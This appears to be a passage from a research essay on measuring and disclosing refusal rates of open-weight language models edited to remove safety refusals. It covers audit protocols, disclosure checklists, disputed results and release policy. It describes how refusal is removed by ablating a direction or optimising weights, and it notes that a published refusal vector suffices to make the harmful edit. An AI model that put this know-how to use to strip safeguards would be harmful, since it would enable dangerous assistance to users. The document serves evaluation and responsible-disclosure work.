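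In February 2026, NIST published AI 800-3, which recommends that evaluators state the statistical model behind their analysis and illustrates this with 22 models on three benchmarks. These methods describe uncertainty in evaluating a fixed model, but for an edited model, the search that produced the edit adds further uncertainty.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues dealt with searches in their 2019 paper *Show Your Work*. They argued that a best result means little without the number of attempts behind it, and proposed reporting the expected best result for each possible budget. Their formula is for scores where higher is better, but it is easily reversed for refusal. Suppose a random search tried N candidates, with refusal rates sorted from lowest (r₁) to highest (r_N). The expected lowest rate among n random draws from them is

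E = Σ rᵢ [((N − i + 1)/N)ⁿ − ((N − i)/N)ⁿ]

The bracketed term is the chance that candidate i is the best of the n draws. With four candidates at 10%, 40%, 60% and 90%, the expected best is 50% after one draw, 34% after two, 21% after four and 12% after ten. Two laboratories could use the same method on the same model and report 34% and 12% only because one made two draws and the other made ten.

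The formula assumes that the draws are independent. Software that uses early results to choose later candidates breaks this assumption, so for such a search it is better to publish the best rate so far after each candidate. Readers can compute this from Young's released logs, which record every candidate in order. Those rates come from development prompts, so they show how the search progressed but can't replace a result on held-out prompts.

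### Young's minimum audit

Young proposes a protocol specifically for edited models, intended for people who want to know whether a model resists refusal removal. It would include at least:

- one method that removes a refusal direction and one that optimises a more general change to the weights
- two search seeds for each model and method
- held-out prompts from more than one source
- two automatic judges
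- results at more than one limit on KL divergence
- KL divergence over whole answers, and a test of the model's other abilities
- human labels for a random sample of answers on which the scorers disagree, and for a smaller sample on which they agree

His failed difference-in-means edit of Gemma-4-31B shows why testing a single method is not enough. An auditor who tried only that method would have concluded that the model resists editing, but it did not resist the optimisation-based method.

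A second seed is just as clearly needed. After the optimisation-based edit, the newer of the two small Qwen models refused 14.2 points more than the older one. When Young repeated both searches with another seed, the difference was 0.0 points. Refusal rates changed in all ten repeated cases, by as much as 25.2 points.

Varying the KL limit also matters, because a result at one limit can't distinguish a model whose refusal can't be removed by editing from one whose refusal can be removed only by a very disruptive edit. In the failed Gemma search, only candidates with a first-token divergence above 3, thirty times the permitted value, brought refusal on the development prompts below 98%. Those candidates presumably also did more damage to the model.

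The required human labels could narrow the estimated refusal rate considerably. The phrase list and WildGuard disagreed on 28.3% of the answers from Young's 42 edited models, and his figures imply that they agreed that about 21.6% were refusals. If the labels on which they agree are right, the true rate is between 21.6% (none of the disputed answers is a refusal) and 49.9% (all of them are). Labelling 100 randomly chosen disputed answers would estimate the share of refusals among them to within about 10 points, and so the overall rate to within about 3 points.

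The smaller sample tests the assumption that labels are right when the judge and the phrase list agree. If people found no errors in 50 such answers, the 95% Wilson interval would still allow a shared error rate of up to 7%. A sample of that size is enough to detect frequent shared errors, but not to rule out occasional ones.

Search time does not make the protocol impractical. For Young's larger models, the median search on one data-centre graphics processor took 18 minutes with a direction-based method and 81 minutes with the optimisation-based one. A second seed roughly doubles the search time, and evaluation adds more.

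Young acknowledges that his own study falls short of this standard because it used one seed for each larger model and no human labels. He also notes that even a full audit would leave out random decoding, reasoning modes and attacks that retrain the model. Most readers of a model card want to know whether one published percentage is right, and the protocol addresses a different question. Checking that percentage depends more on what the publisher wrote down than on how many methods the publisher tried.

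### The disclosure list

The following list comes from the cases in the previous sections. Each item appears with the check that outsiders cannot do if that item is missing. The checks are re-scoring (labelling the stored answers again), re-running (generating new answers from the same edited model) and re-creation (making the edit again).

| Group | What to disclose | Check lost without it | Why it matters |
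|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Original model: exact revision or file hashes | re-creation | publishers can replace files under the same name |
| | Edited model: file hashes | re-running | a checker may have a different file |
| | Precision and quantiser of both models | re-running | three 4.5-bit versions of one model differed by 11 points |
| Edit | Contrast prompts: the list, or source, number and seed | re-creation | their topic moved one model's result by over 70 points |
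| | Direction: method, layer and token position | re-creation | each combination gives a different vector |
| | Ablation: weights or activations, layers, matrices, strength, any rescaling | re-creation | "ablation at layer 5" can describe two operations |
| | Steering: coefficient, vector length, typical activation length, layers and tokens | re-running, re-creation | one multiplier gave pushes 29 times apart |
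| | Search: number of candidates, seed, selection rule, KL limit and tokens it covers | re-creation | a new seed moved rates by a median of 9.4 points |
| Generation | Test prompts: full list, sources, overlap with development prompts | re-running | one edit left 7% refusal on one cybersecurity set and 51% on another |
| | Chat template, system prompt and reasoning mode | re-running | a system prompt changed attack success by up to 58.5 points |
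| | Temperature, sampling seed, answers per prompt, length limit | re-running | five answers per prompt can give 1%, 10% or 41% |
| | Software, hardware, batch size, cache precision | exact re-running | a 2-bit cache cut one rate from 72.8% to 13.4% |
| Scoring | Full phrase list, or the judge's name, version, instructions and temperature | re-scoring | the same answers gave 23% and 6% |
| | How much of each answer the scorer reads | re-scoring | late disclaimers can count as refusals |
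| | Rule for broken, unfinished and empty answers, with the share of each | re-scoring | one 46-point effect vanished under another rule |
| | Human labels on a sample of answers | none, but re-scoring can then confirm only consistency | nobody has validated WildGuard on edited models |
| Statistics | Counts for each prompt set, and for the unedited model in the same set-up | arithmetic; size of the effect | similar final rates hid falls of 23 and 50 points |
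| | Interval, with what it covers, and variation between identical runs | any check, since a mismatch may be chance | labels change even under greedy decoding |
| | For two models, the prompts only one of them refused | paired test | the same two rates can give p = 0.03 or 0.18 |
| | Refusal of harmless prompts, and a test of other abilities | none, but damage stays hidden | a broken model may appear compliant |
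| Stored artefacts | One label per prompt and model | recomputing the percentage | |
| | Full answers, or a way for a checker to obtain them | re-scoring | |
| | Edited weights, or the vector for a run-time edit | re-running | |
| | Code, configuration and logs, including failed runs | re-creation | |

Few authors will disclose everything, and some have good reasons not to, so the list separates checks to show readers which kinds of confirmation are available. For example, an author who keeps the weights private but stores the answers can still make re-scoring possible, while one who publishes the weights but not the recipe makes re-running possible.

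Some items matter even when no check strictly depends on them. Without the batch size, a checker can still run the model but can't tell whether a two-point mismatch comes from different batches or from a different file. Logs are similarly useful for re-creation because they record details that a description of the intended procedure would leave out. Three of Young's ten second-seed searches used a smaller batch because the first attempt had run out of memory, and excluding them reduces his estimate of the run-to-run standard deviation from 9.2 to 7.2 points. He also restarted one interrupted search from scratch and resumed another.

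One line is enough to clarify an ambiguous unit. In *Kernelized Activation Steering*, Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) measure strength as a step length and state how it converts to an ordinary steering coefficient where the two methods coincide.

Much of the disclosure can fit in a model card. For the imaginary model from the scoring section, which originally refused to give cake recipes, it might read:

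> The edited model refused 31 of 200 held-out recipe requests (15.5%; 95% Wilson interval 11.1–21.2%), and the original refused 188 (94%). The interval applies only to this edit and this judge. The edit from a second search seed left 44 refusals (22%). The original and edited models ran at 16 bits with the original's chat template, no system prompt, greedy decoding and at most 512 tokens. The judge read whole answers. Three answers were broken and 12 were unfinished, and none of these counts as a refusal. Two people labelled 100 answers and disagreed with the judge on six. The repository contains file hashes, the test prompts, the judge's instructions, software versions, search logs, and the answer and label for every prompt.

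In about 100 words, a reader learns that the choice of search seed mattered more than the sampling error in the first result.

### An appendix that also lists what won't reproduce

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, give an example of good documentation. They looked for directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that correspond to deception, awareness of high stakes and sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the facts), and steered the model along them. They didn't study refusal, but their experiments have the same parts as a refusal study, including contrast data, layers, coefficients and a judge model.

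Their reproducibility appendix lists the model, its 8-bit precision, the seed, the GPU and the layers for each behaviour. It also explains why repeating the analysis should give the same numbers. They set one seed for the whole run and gave each random step its own local generator, so running parts of the analysis in a different order doesn't change the data splits. They also fixed the input files by hash or revision, pinned the software package versions and used greedy decoding throughout.

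Python's built-in hash function can give different values for the same text each time the program starts. If an analysis uses those values to divide data into groups, the groups can change between runs even with a fixed seed. Bajwa and Poesio avoided this by numbering the groups in sorted order.

The appendix also lists three things that can vary. The judge's scores can shift because the provider doesn't guarantee identical outputs even at temperature 0, and both the last digits of any number and the wording of steered answers can differ on other hardware. A checker who gets a slightly different judge score therefore knows this was expected. According to the appendix, the steered layers were chosen with a deterministic measure, so drift in the judge can't change that choice.

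They define their steering coefficient clearly. A coefficient of +1 moves the average activation without the behaviour onto the average activation with it, which in the first section's toy example is the step from (1, 1) to (4, 5). A coefficient of +2 moves it twice as far, whatever the vector's length in a given layer.

Finally, they publish the results at all seven coefficients, along with a coherence score. These are the judge's ratings, from 1 to 10, for one direction meant to induce sycophancy, tested on arithmetic questions:

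| Coefficient | Sycophancy | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 8.17 |
| +0.5 | 1.12 | 9.21 |
| +1 | 9.42 | 4.17 |
| +2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A paper that reported only the result at +0.5 could conclude that the direction does nothing, while one that gave only the +1 result and left out coherence could claim that the direction controls sycophancy almost perfectly. At +2 the sycophancy score is back at the minimum because the text has become incoherent. Publishing a table like this in a refusal study would make it much harder to mistake incoherent text for successful refusal removal.

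The appendix describes the results its authors expect from a repeat run, but an independent run on the same kind of hardware would be needed to test that expectation. They used an 8-bit model, so anyone adopting this template should also record the batch size, given what Abbas and colleagues found about 8-bit answers.

### A model card from August 2026

The first public claim concerns an edited 8-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B. Daily News' *Standardizing Reproducibility for LLM Refusal Benchmarks in Model Cards* summarises a community discussion of the model's card. The card reportedly gives refusal rates of 0 to 6% for the edited model with reasoning turned off, and 63.6 to 99% for the original. The uploader ran the test and counted refusals by their opening phrases. According to the summary, the card provides no raw answers, decoding settings or labels for individual prompts. This account is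 second-hand, so a reader should check it against the card before criticising the uploader.

The card meets some of the requirements. It reports the original model's refusal rates, the reasoning mode, and the general type of scorer. On STREAM's scale, scoring would probably get half a point. Generation would get at most half a point, and stored answers and labels would get none.

The missing answers matter most because the scorer is the least reliable part of the measurement. With the error rates of Khan and colleagues' phrase list, a measured rate of 6% would correspond to a true rate of about 10%. With the much larger undercount in the developers' forum report that Young cites, the true rate could be around 40%. A scorer that checks only the opening of a response may miss still more.

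The edit very probably still had a large effect, though its exact size is uncertain. Even if the smallest original rate and the largest edited rate belong to the same prompts, the measured refusal rate fell by 57.6 percentage points. For the true rate to have stayed at 63.6%, the phrase list would have had to miss more than nine in ten of the edited model's refusals.

The ranges presumably cover several prompt sets, so readers need the two models' rates side by side for each set. They also need the counts, because a rate of 63.6% could mean 7 refusals out of 11 prompts (95% Wilson interval 35 to 85%) or 318 out of 500 (59 to 68%).

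Because the edited model is in an 8-bit format, the card should also specify whether the original ran in the same format. Rounding alone could not plausibly explain a gap this large, but it could shift either rate by several points.

Young also reports refusal rates for the same base model. His rate for the original is within the card's range, but all four of his edited versions refused more often than the card reports for its edit. Some public edits of other models also have lower refusal rates than his, so a lower rate isn't suspicious in itself.

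If the answers still exist, the uploader could settle the scoring question without running the model again by releasing them to a checker, with one label per prompt. A judge model and a few human readers could then score them again. Even a random 100 of the answers counted as compliance would help. If people found no refusals among them, the scorer would be missing refusals in at most about 4% of the answers it counted as compliance.

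If the answers are gone, checking the count requires re-running the evaluation, and the uploader would first have to supply the missing decoding settings. Anyone with the edited weights could also test them on new held-out prompts. This would measure how often the model refuses those prompts, which may be what most readers want to know, but a different result would not show that the uploader had miscounted.

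### Near zero on 800 prompts, or 28 refusals out of 32

In November 2026, one party to a public dispute reportedly measured near-zero refusals on more than 800 prompts, while another found that a model with a different name refused 28 out of 32.

Chance can't explain the difference between these results if they describe the same model, prompts and procedure. The 95% Wilson interval is 72 to 95% for 28 out of 32, and 0 to 0.5% for zero out of 800. A handful of refusals among the 800 would raise that upper limit only slightly. The two intervals are far from overlapping, even though the smaller test's is wide.

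The names are therefore the first thing to check. Publishers may rename a model without changing its weights, release a compressed copy under a new name, or release a different edit under a similar one. If both parties publish the hashes of their weight files, anyone can check whether the files are identical. Different hashes don't prove that the models behave differently, because converting a file to another format also changes its hash. If the hashes differ, the parties need to establish where each file came from.

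Both figures could be correct even if the weights are identical. Suppose the edited model refuses 14 of 16 prompts of one kind and answers the rest of the 800. Its overall refusal rate is 14/800, or 1.75%, which could fairly be called near zero. If the 32 prompts are all of that kind, the same rate of refusal gives 28 refusals. The Kimi K2 edit is a milder case, with very different rates on two sets of cybersecurity requests.

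To find the cause, the parties could begin by exchanging stored answers and scoring both collections with the same judge. If the disagreement survives, a neutral tester could put both prompt sets to both models, with one template, one software version, one length limit and one scorer:

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| One model refuses most of both sets, and the other answers nearly all of both | different weights |
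| Both models refuse most of the 32 prompts and answer nearly all of the 800 | different prompts |
| Both models answer nearly everything, or both refuse nearly everything | generation or scoring in one of the original tests |

This takes about 1,700 answers, fewer than Young generated for two models on his 972 harmful prompts. A mixed result, such as one model refusing only the 32 prompts, would mean that the weights and the prompts both matter. The labels for individual prompts would then show which kinds of request the two edits affect differently.

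## How much to publish when the edited model can be misused

An author who followed the whole disclosure list would publish the edited weights, the recipe for the edit and the full text of every answer. This would let anyone check the refusal rate, but it would also let them download a model that answers harmful requests, make more like it, or read the harmful answers without running a model.

### Reasons to publish

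Independent checks are rare in AI safety research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and only one person coded the papers. Withholding the materials needed for these checks makes them even rarer.

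Openness also matters for tests of defences. Young cites a study of defences against tampering with Llama-3.1-8B. An attacker who tried 96 edits and kept the best one still succeeded 79 to 98% of the time, against 99% on the undefended model. A test with one poorly chosen edit could have made these defences look strong. If a developer claims that a model resists refusal removal, outsiders need to know which edits the developer tried. It also helps if they can test new defences against a fixed set of edited models.

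This case assumes that somebody will do the checking and that publication gives people with bad intentions little they couldn't already get. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a widely used editing tool, argued more broadly in an NPR story republished by WXXI News that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, existing power structures would become permanent. That is an argument for having unrestricted models at all, and a reader can reject it and still want refusal rates to be checkable.

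### Reasons to hold back

The first reason for restraint is that nobody can recall a published model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked models on Hugging Face after someone removed their safety training. Other people repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, in other formats and under other accounts, so deleting the original leaves the copies in place.

The second premise is that the model's answers would help someone do harm. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary on a pilot benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, addresses the usual objection that the information is already on the internet. The testers ran equivalent web searches for each prompt and graded how far the model's answer went beyond the results. Of 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons that went beyond the search results.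 The two models without safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

However, 25 of the 27 models still had their safety training. The comparison shows that a language model can add something to what a search engine provides. An author deciding whether to release an edited model needs instead to compare it with the edited models that anyone can already download. *Guardrails Under Test* calls for developers to test resistance to abliteration before release, and it does not argue against open weights. Readers would have the same problem checking those test results.

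### How many edited models are already public

The number of public edited models depends on what one counts:

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| WXXI News, May 2026 | models listed as abliterated | over 6,000 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, October 2025 | repositories matching a broad list of keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs, to March 2026 | repositories linked to safety removal, including copies and datasets | 12,360 |
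| 10a Labs, to March 2026 | original models only | 3,471 |

The keyword list in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) included "roleplay", which also describes models that nobody edited to remove refusal. The 10a Labs figure of 3,471 includes models whose safety training was removed by further training, so the number of distinct abliterated models up to March was lower. WXXI News reported a rise from about 600 to over 6,000, which shows rapid growth, but the larger figure probably includes many copies.

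These counts are weak evidence of how well the edits work. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models, which complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones.

One more release can still make a difference, even though there are already thousands. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original models a month in the 22 months before an automated editing tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The method had been public since 2024, so convenience seems to matter as well as knowledge. The tool was probably not the only cause of the increase, since it accounted for only a little over half of the new models. If the rest came from other methods, those methods produced about 155 a month, which is also more than before.

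### What Young released and what he kept

Young's 2026 study shows how an author can divide up the material. He had 46 edited models to decide about, not counting the repeated searches:

| Item | Decision | Check this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for every prompt and model | public | recomputing the percentages |
| Full text of the answers | private | none, so nobody else can re-score |
| Code, configurations and search logs | public | re-creation |
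| Weights of 36 edited models | public | re-running |
| Weights of five edits of OLMo-2-32B | behind a login | re-running |
| Weights of five edits of Gemma-2-27B | private | none, so nobody else can re-run them |

He gives two reasons for releasing weights. Rebuilding an edit from its stored settings doesn't give exactly the same model, so a checker needs the weights he actually tested. Fixed models also give other researchers a common target for defences and detectors.

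His main argument about misuse is that comparable models were already available, since other people had published versions of nine of his ten original models with refusal removed. He notes that this doesn't mean they work equally well. For five of the nine, he tested eight public edits. Four of those edits refused less than his own edits of the same models, but they also changed the answers to harmless prompts more. For the other four models he only confirmed that edited versions existed, so his argument is well supported for five models and plausible for four.

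The tenth model is OLMo-2-32B, for which Young found no public edit with refusal removed. Two of his five edits of this model left residual refusal of 3.6% and 0.5%, among the lowest rates in his study, so his argument doesn't apply to some of his most effective edits. The only protection he added is that anyone who wants the weights must log in to a Hugging Face account and agree to share contact details with him, after which the site approves the request automatically. Young says this records access without limiting it. A record might deter some people and could help an investigation, but it can't stop anyone from passing on a copy.

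In his defence, others could easily make the edit without him, since his direction-based searches typically took about 18 minutes. But uploads jumped after the automated tool appeared, which suggests that a ready-made model reaches people who wouldn't make their own. For this one model, approving requests by hand would have been a better choice, since other researchers could still have re-run his test after a short delay.

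Young made the five Gemma edits private on 9 November 2026 for a legal reason. Google's policy for that model prohibits attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters", but the terms don't define a safety filter, and Young couldn't rule out that the clause covers trained refusal. Public edits of the same original already existed, so misuse was a weaker reason to withhold these, yet they have his strictest restriction. Both restrictions depend on the licence and the availability of other edits, not on an estimate of how much harm a particular edit could do.

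Keeping the answers private gives limited protection. The test prompts come from public sets, most of the weights are public, and decoding was greedy, so anyone with the hardware can generate much the same answers. Privacy still keeps the text out of search engines and away from people who can't run a model of this size. But it has a serious drawback, because it makes the answers harder for others to re-score, and re-scoring would settle whether WildGuard or the phrase list was right about the edited models.

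### Sharing only what each check needs

The three checks need different materials, and an author can give them to a checker without giving them to everyone.

**Re-scoring** requires only the answers and the scoring rule, so the checker doesn't need the edited model. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a study that used one model to attack others, offers a precedent. Its researchers keep the raw answers off the internet but will share them on request with other researchers and with the safety teams of the developers concerned. Before any release, they will also notify the developers of the five open-weight models they attacked. The weakness of this arrangement is that the researchers who produced the result decide who may check it.

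An author can reduce this problem by publishing the label and a hash of every stored answer. The checker then chooses which answers to see and uses the hashes to confirm that they are the ones the author scored. Checking fifty randomly chosen answers would be enough to catch frequent errors, though not occasional ones.

An author could publish the model's refusals and restrict its other answers, since a genuine refusal contains nothing dangerous. But somebody has to read the answers first. In the pilot reported in *Guardrails Under Test*, 15% of answers warned the user and then supplied the content anyway. A phrase list would count many of these as refusals, and an author who relied on it would publish the material that the restriction was meant to cover.

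Re-running an experiment requires the edited weights, or at least a way to prompt the edited model. An author can send the weights to one outside group, or a third party can host the model and let checkers submit prompts. Hosting keeps the weights in one place but lets checkers see less. Charnock and colleagues argue that restricted access makes outside evaluators miss more problems, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026). With Fafuła's template fault, for example, a checker who could see only the answers would not know that the model had received a mangled system prompt. A host should therefore also return the exact text the model received and its token count.

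Withholding the layers and strength of an edit hurts a checker more than an attacker. An attacker can use any edit that makes the model comply, and can find one by trying many combinations of layers and strengths, which takes perhaps 18 minutes of computing time. A checker has to rebuild the particular edit behind the published rate. Without its settings, the checker may never find out whether a different result comes from a different setting or from a false claim.

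This reasoning applies only to methods that are already public. If a method defeats a previously unbeaten defence, its description gives attackers what they lack. An author might then reasonably share the description first with the defence's developer and one independent group.

Most published refusal rates describe one edited model. Other researchers can confirm such a rate by re-scoring the model's outputs or re-running the model while the edit stays private.

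### Claims about how refusal works

Many papers include claims beyond the refusal rate. If researchers report that a model's refusal depends on a single direction, an outside group can't confirm this just by finding that the edited weights refuse only 3% of prompts. Young's optimisation-based method also produced models with little refusal, and it doesn't look for a refusal direction. To test the explanation, the group has to compute the direction from the contrast prompts, remove it, and compare the result with the effect of removing something else.

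The objection is therefore right that conclusions about mechanism require re-creation. So does the claim that a model resists refusal removal, since outsiders must be able to try the failed edit and then a better one, as Young did with Gemma-4-31B.

Researchers can publish everything for a small, old model that adds little to what is available, and share the recipe for a more capable one with only a few independent groups. Young cites work on edited code models that complied with harmful requests but whose success at the tasks was limited by their size. If the mechanism is general, others can confirm it on the small model. But it may not be general. The 2024 method worked on 13 models, and then Young's version of it had no useful effect on Gemma-4-31B. The few groups with access to the larger model would have to test whether the mechanism holds there, and everyone else would have to trust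 their results.

An experimenter who tests only whether adding a refusal direction makes a model decline ordinary requests can still enable misuse by publishing the vector. In the 2024 experiment, ablating the same vector removed refusal, so a file containing it is enough to make the harmful edit.

### Rules for staged release

Conferences have begun to deal with this conflict, mostly in general terms. In its checklist, as reprinted in *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), NeurIPS asks authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse to provide safeguards for controlled use, such as usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters. NeurIPS acknowledges that this is difficult and asks for a good-faith effort. Usage guidelines are hard to enforce when people run the weights on their own computers, and those people can switch off a safety filter.

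USENIX, which runs a major computer security conference, is stricter about sharing. For its 2026 conference, authors had to make their materials available during review or explain in an appendix why they couldn't. Under its *Call for Artifacts*, authors can withhold something for licensing or ethical reasons but must share the rest permanently, and the conference rejects papers that withhold materials without a satisfactory reason. For 2027, USENIX also asks reviewers to judge the ethics of the research and its implications, and may reject papers on those grounds. A refusal-removal paper could therefore be rejected for withholding materials without good reason or for releasing materials that reviewers consider unethical to publish.

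Navaie's proposal is more detailed. It has four levels of disclosure, and the last column here applies them to refusal removal:

| Level | What the author does | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | releases code, data and results | labels, counts, scoring rule, hashes |
| Public with redactions | removes sensitive details and logs the reason | answers that a person has confirmed as refusals |
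| Controlled access | shares sensitive material with vetted checkers | other answers, edited weights |
| Delayed release | announces the material now and releases it later | recipe for a new method |

Delaying publication is less useful here than in software security, where the developer can fix a flaw before the details come out. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded, so a delay protects only later models. This difference illustrates a 2020 argument by Shevlane and Dafoe, reported in *Autonomous Research Agents*, that disclosure helps attackers in some fields and defenders in others, and that AI researchers shouldn't simply copy the norms for software flaws.

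Navaie also proposes that a committee, including an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert, decide whether to restrict material. The committee records who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm is, what could reduce it, which level applies and when to reconsider. It shouldn't approve a restriction if any of these is missing from the record. A public log names the members and the kind of material they withheld. Anyone can appeal to a second committee, and at least half of its members must be new. These rules make it harder to use safety as an excuse for hiding a weak result.

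Young's release would fall short of Navaie's standard. He explains what he withheld, but he gives checkers no way to obtain the answers and sets no date for reconsidering his decision, though both would be easy to add. Setting up a committee is a lot to ask of a hobbyist who publishes an edited model from home, but the model card can still state what the uploader withheld and why, who can ask for it, and when the uploader will review the decision.
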